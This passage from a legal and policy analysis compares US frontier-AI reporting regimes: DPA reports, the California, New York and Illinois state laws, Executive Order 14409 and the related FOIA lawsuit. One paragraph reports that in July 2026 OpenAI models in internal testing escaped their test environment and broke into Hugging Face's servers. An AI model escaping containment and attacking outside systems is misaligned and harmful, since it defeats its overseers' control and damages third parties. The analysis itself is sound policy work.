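The reports on foreign cloud customers would be the slowest to revive. The president would first have to delegate the IEEPA powers again, and the emergency over foreign hacking that the proposal relied on would still have to be in effect. Commerce would then have to settle the technical conditions it left out of its 2024 draft and deal with the objection based on the Stored Communications Act.

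The Trump administration has not been generally reluctant to use the DPA. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the president gave the Energy Secretary new powers under the act in March 2026, and by April had issued findings declaring natural gas and other energy supplies essential to defense. In October Trump announced another $150 million to increase gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). These actions concerned spending, which has its own legal conditions, so they are only weak evidence of how quickly the government could demand information.

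The industrial surveys have also continued. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey on 16 November 2026 of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry. Far fewer companies would have to answer questions about frontier AI.

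## 2025 and 2026: state reporting laws and federal review by agreement

After President Trump revoked the 2023 order, no federal rule required developers to report their largest training runs. California passed a reporting law eight months later, and New York and Illinois followed in 2026. The federal government relied on agreements with companies instead, and in June 2026 it began setting up a system for examining new models before release. The state laws make developers publish much of what the DPA scheme would have kept confidential. The federal system may give officials earlier access to the models themselves, but the government has kept the system's rules secret.

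### Who has to report under the state laws

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modeled much of its law on the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

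All three use the 2023 order's general threshold of 10^26 operations and count fine-tuning and other later training toward it. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by treating each stage as a separate run, which the quarterly rule might have allowed.

In other respects the state laws are narrower than the 2023 order. They don't set a separate, lower threshold for biological models, and the owner of a very large computing cluster doesn't have to report it. They apply only to foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks.

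The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can train. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet could easily pay for a training run at the compute threshold, which cost about $100 million, but would not count as large.

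### What developers publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

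The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for recognizing dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

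New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have nearly the same requirements. But New York's act requires a description "in detail", and Illinois's does not require the framework until 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect.

Test results and the protection of model weights were also central to the DPA reports, but only officials could read the reports. Under the state laws, a customer can compare two developers' safety thresholds, and a researcher can point out that a system card omits a test the developer promised in its framework. The state can also act, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. By contrast, describing safety measures to BIS did not commit a company to keeping them.

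### What only state officials receive

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

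In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services; in New York, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; and in Illinois, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The definition of an incident excludes some serious events, such as thefts of model weights that cause no death or bodily injury. A developer would have no duty to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if nobody was hurt. Yet preventing such thefts was one of the main reasons the 2023 order required developers to report on their security.

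In July 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent evaluators found that some 700 AI agents took part, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over federal AI reviews. Assuming nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, OpenAI had to report the attack to California only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI did publish a 37-page account of the attack.

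Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. By default, they do this every three months, the same interval as in the quarterly rule. Of the reports the state laws require, these summaries are the most similar to the DPA reports, because they can cover models the public doesn't know about.

Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

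### Redactions and public-records laws

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction in advance.

The developer also does not have to send the full text to the state. In Illinois, even the agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted audit report. BIS could demand a complete answer from a company but had to keep it from the public. The states give the public more information than BIS did, though their own officials may see less than BIS could.

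Each state exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law, and Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. These clauses refer directly to the public-records laws, so they avoid the uncertainty over whether section 705(d) of the DPA lets the government refuse a FOIA request.

New York's clause may contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore protects nothing, but a court would probably reject the argument because the legislature's intention is obvious.

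The exemptions let officials refuse a request for a report. Unlike section 705(d), however, SB 53 does not make it a crime for an official to disclose one. California may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks. The federal FOIA would apply to any copy held by a federal agency, and a state's exemption would not bind that agency. The developer would have to rely mainly on the federal exemption for confidential business information.

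The public will see anonymous totals in annual state reports on incidents. California must produce its first report from 1 January 2027, New York a year later and Illinois by the start of 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company an entry describes.

### Whether any state requires notice of a training run

No state law requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts. New York's RAISE Act comes closest. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, but does not have to mention any model or training run. The company normally renews it every two years. Illinois has a similar requirement with annual renewal.

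Both laws let the state office decide what information the statement must contain, so New York or Illinois could try to add questions about planned training runs. A developer would probably object that the legislature's list of required contents does not include training plans.

New York's law also does not cover a company planning its first frontier training run. A company becomes a frontier developer only when it has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so it does not have to file anything before then.

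Suppose a large developer in California plans in December 2026 to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 March 2027. The run ends on 30 April, and staff begin using the model in May. The developer assesses the risks of that use in June and releases the model in September. Under the quarterly rule, the company would have notified BIS by 15 January, six weeks before the run began. Under SB 53, the state might first learn of the model from an internal-use summary that summer, and the public from the transparency report in September. If the company had decided never to release the model, it would not have had to publish a transparency report.

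The state filings would make it harder for BIS to justify asking again about incidents or published safety policies in a new federal survey. They would be less of an obstacle to questions about training schedules or cluster locations, which they do not contain.

### State penalties

In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A pre-enactment version of Illinois's SB 315 set the same amounts as New York. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

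Companies that fail to file a disclosure statement in New York face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a missing company will be easy to notice.

The fines are far higher than the DPA's maximum of $10,000, though still small for a company that can pay for frontier training runs. Unlike the DPA, the reporting provisions carry no prison term. The fines apply only to large developers. The startup with rich investors and no revenue must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

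### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In 2024, before the revocation, the AI Safety Institute at NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These were the federal government's first substitute for compulsory reports. Under them, NIST would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

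Under such an agreement, officials can test a model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its tests, which gives them better evidence than a survey answer. However, the agreements are of little use for finding out who plans to train a model, and they did not provide for public reporting of the results.

The center published some assessments of its own. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an opinion article by an AI policy consultant (De Mooy, 2026), the administration reportedly told it to stop in June 2026.

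### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that the administration has removed regulatory burdens but that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a test and a voluntary framework.

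The test is a classified benchmarking process for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Computing power does not matter under the order, so a model trained with relatively little of it could be covered if it was very good at breaking into networks. This addresses one of the main objections to the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the test concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon, although it could have been under the 2023 order.

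The framework was to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"; and
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The order does not specify what happens if officials have not finished within the 30 days.

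Section 705(d) does not protect what companies provide, because the government is not using its DPA power to obtain it. The order calls instead for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The topics listed go beyond section 705(d), which does not limit how the government uses a report or require it to store the report securely. But a company whose secrets leaked might have to rely on its agreement and general trade secret law, without the specific criminal ban in the DPA.

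Such a voluntary agreement could also reduce what the public learns under state law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a nondisclosure term prohibited a developer from publishing something that California requires, the developer could argue that the federal contract prevailed and leave that information out of its state report.

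### How voluntary the review is

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers still decide when to release models publicly and that the government has no veto. But the firm warned clients that the voluntary terms might later appear in government contracts and procurement standards.

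The disclaimer limits only that section of the order, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, BIS imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide within 90 minutes. BIS allowed some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit the distribution of its newest models to partners the government had vetted, according to Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026).

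De Mooy thinks the companies probably went along because resisting would have hurt them more than complying. This is an inference about their motives, but a reasonable one. A developer deciding whether to join the framework in August knew that BIS had taken a competitor's best models off the market in an afternoon. Declining could still be risky, even though the order sets no penalty for it.

### A framework nobody outside can read

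On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had finished the framework on time. The official would not describe it and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government has not named the participating companies or the legal authority for the framework.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to BIS, the Treasury, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The group asked for the framework's text and for records identifying the companies and the legal authority. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under the same order.

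The group wanted a fast answer because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. ONCD replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day legal deadline for responding to the request for faster processing. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington (case 1:26-cv-03064).

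Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026): the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that companies had received, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies, which had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. The refusal is the latest known step in the case.

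The letter came with an index of the withheld records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three FOIA exemptions for it, and each raises a question:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, although the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The document may quote the classified threshold, or officials may have classified it later. Either way, the government maintains that it cannot separate any part for release.
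- Exemption 3 requires a statute that protects the information. Section 705(d) would be a poor candidate, because officials wrote the framework themselves and did not obtain it from a company under the DPA.
- Exemption 5 protects internal government communications, mainly drafts and advice that precede a decision. It suits another record in the index, a draft executive order from May, better than a finished framework.

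In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 does not protect final opinions explaining decisions an agency has already made. Protect Democracy could argue that a finished framework is similar. The government could reply that the framework is voluntary, so it neither records a decision nor binds anyone. That reply would be weaker if officials have already given the framework to selected AI companies, as the complaint alleges, because the document would then be hard to call internal. A judge could resolve much of this dispute by privately reviewing the seven pages at issue.

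### The arguments over secret rules

Most of the DPA scheme's rules were public, although the submissions were secret. Anyone could read the 2023 order's thresholds and list of topics, and BIS invited comments on its draft rule for quarterly reports. The main exception was the January 2024 questionnaire, which BIS never published. In 2026 the public can read Executive Order 14409, but not the framework that puts it into practice.

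The administration prefers voluntary cooperation, which the order presents as a way to handle security risks without the burdensome regulation that the administration says would stifle innovation. The government has explained less fully why it is keeping the framework itself from the public, offering little beyond the official's remark and the FOIA exemptions.

It could make a reasonable security argument. A published cyber threshold might reveal to an adversary which abilities worry American officials most, or help a developer train a model to score just below it. Details of how agencies store unreleased models would help someone steal them. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

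Protect Democracy says it is asking for the procedures, participants and criteria for access, not the classified benchmark or threshold. It argues that without this information, Congress cannot oversee the program, courts cannot review it, and a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out why. The group also worries about favoritism. It has not shown that any company received special treatment, but secret criteria would make such treatment very hard to detect.

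De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She draws a comparison with export controls, under which the government has for decades published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes a public screen for AI models, based on computing power or capabilities, alongside the classified tests, so that developers could predict whether the government would want to review a model. She also wants annual statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

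This seems the better position. A threshold of 10^26 operations revealed no secrets, and a developer could check whether a training run met it with a short calculation. Cyber capabilities are harder to define in public, so a published definition might have to be vague. But even a vague definition would be more useful to a developer than having to ask the NSA, and statistics on completed reviews would reveal very little about how to pass one.

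### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. It is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

The White House added deadlines on 3 December. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

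The accord could bring auditors into American AI companies a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies will have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and hiring an auditor does not by itself inform the government or the public about a model. Illinois prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer and requires the developer to publish a redacted report. An audit under the accord would be as useful to outsiders as an Illinois audit only if it came with similar conditions.

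### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would give the federal government a firmer legal basis. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. De Mooy says it would require independent audits and use the threshold of 10^26 operations. H.R. 6356 would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. Neither source describes a duty to report a planned training run, so these proposals resemble the state laws more than the DPA scheme.

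Two proposed laws would treat confidentiality differently from the DPA. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would make some transparency compulsory. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, whereas section 705(d) of the DPA gives Congress no right to be notified.

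To keep other reports secret, Congress will have to cite Exemption 3 of FOIA in the new law. It could protect training schedules and security plans this way while leaving the thresholds, the questions and the number of reports public.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who reports | What triggers it | Who receives it | What is kept secret | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
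| DPA scheme (2023 order) | Developers and owners of very large clusters | Planned or current work on a model above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data), or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | BIS | All answers | A fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A model's release, an incident or an internal-use assessment, for models above 10^26 operations | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and redacted passages | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
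| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a company filing | The public and the Department of Financial Services | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a company filing and, from 2028, an annual audit | The public, the emergency management agency, the attorney general and auditors | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, in the bill before enactment |
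| Commerce testing agreements | Companies that sign | A major new model | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test results, unless the center or the company publishes them | No duty to sign |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities | The NSA and other agencies | The framework, the threshold and the participants | No penalty in the order |
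| Accord of September 2026 | Six companies named in December | The company's own commitment | Outside auditors | Depends on the terms of each audit | Voluntary |
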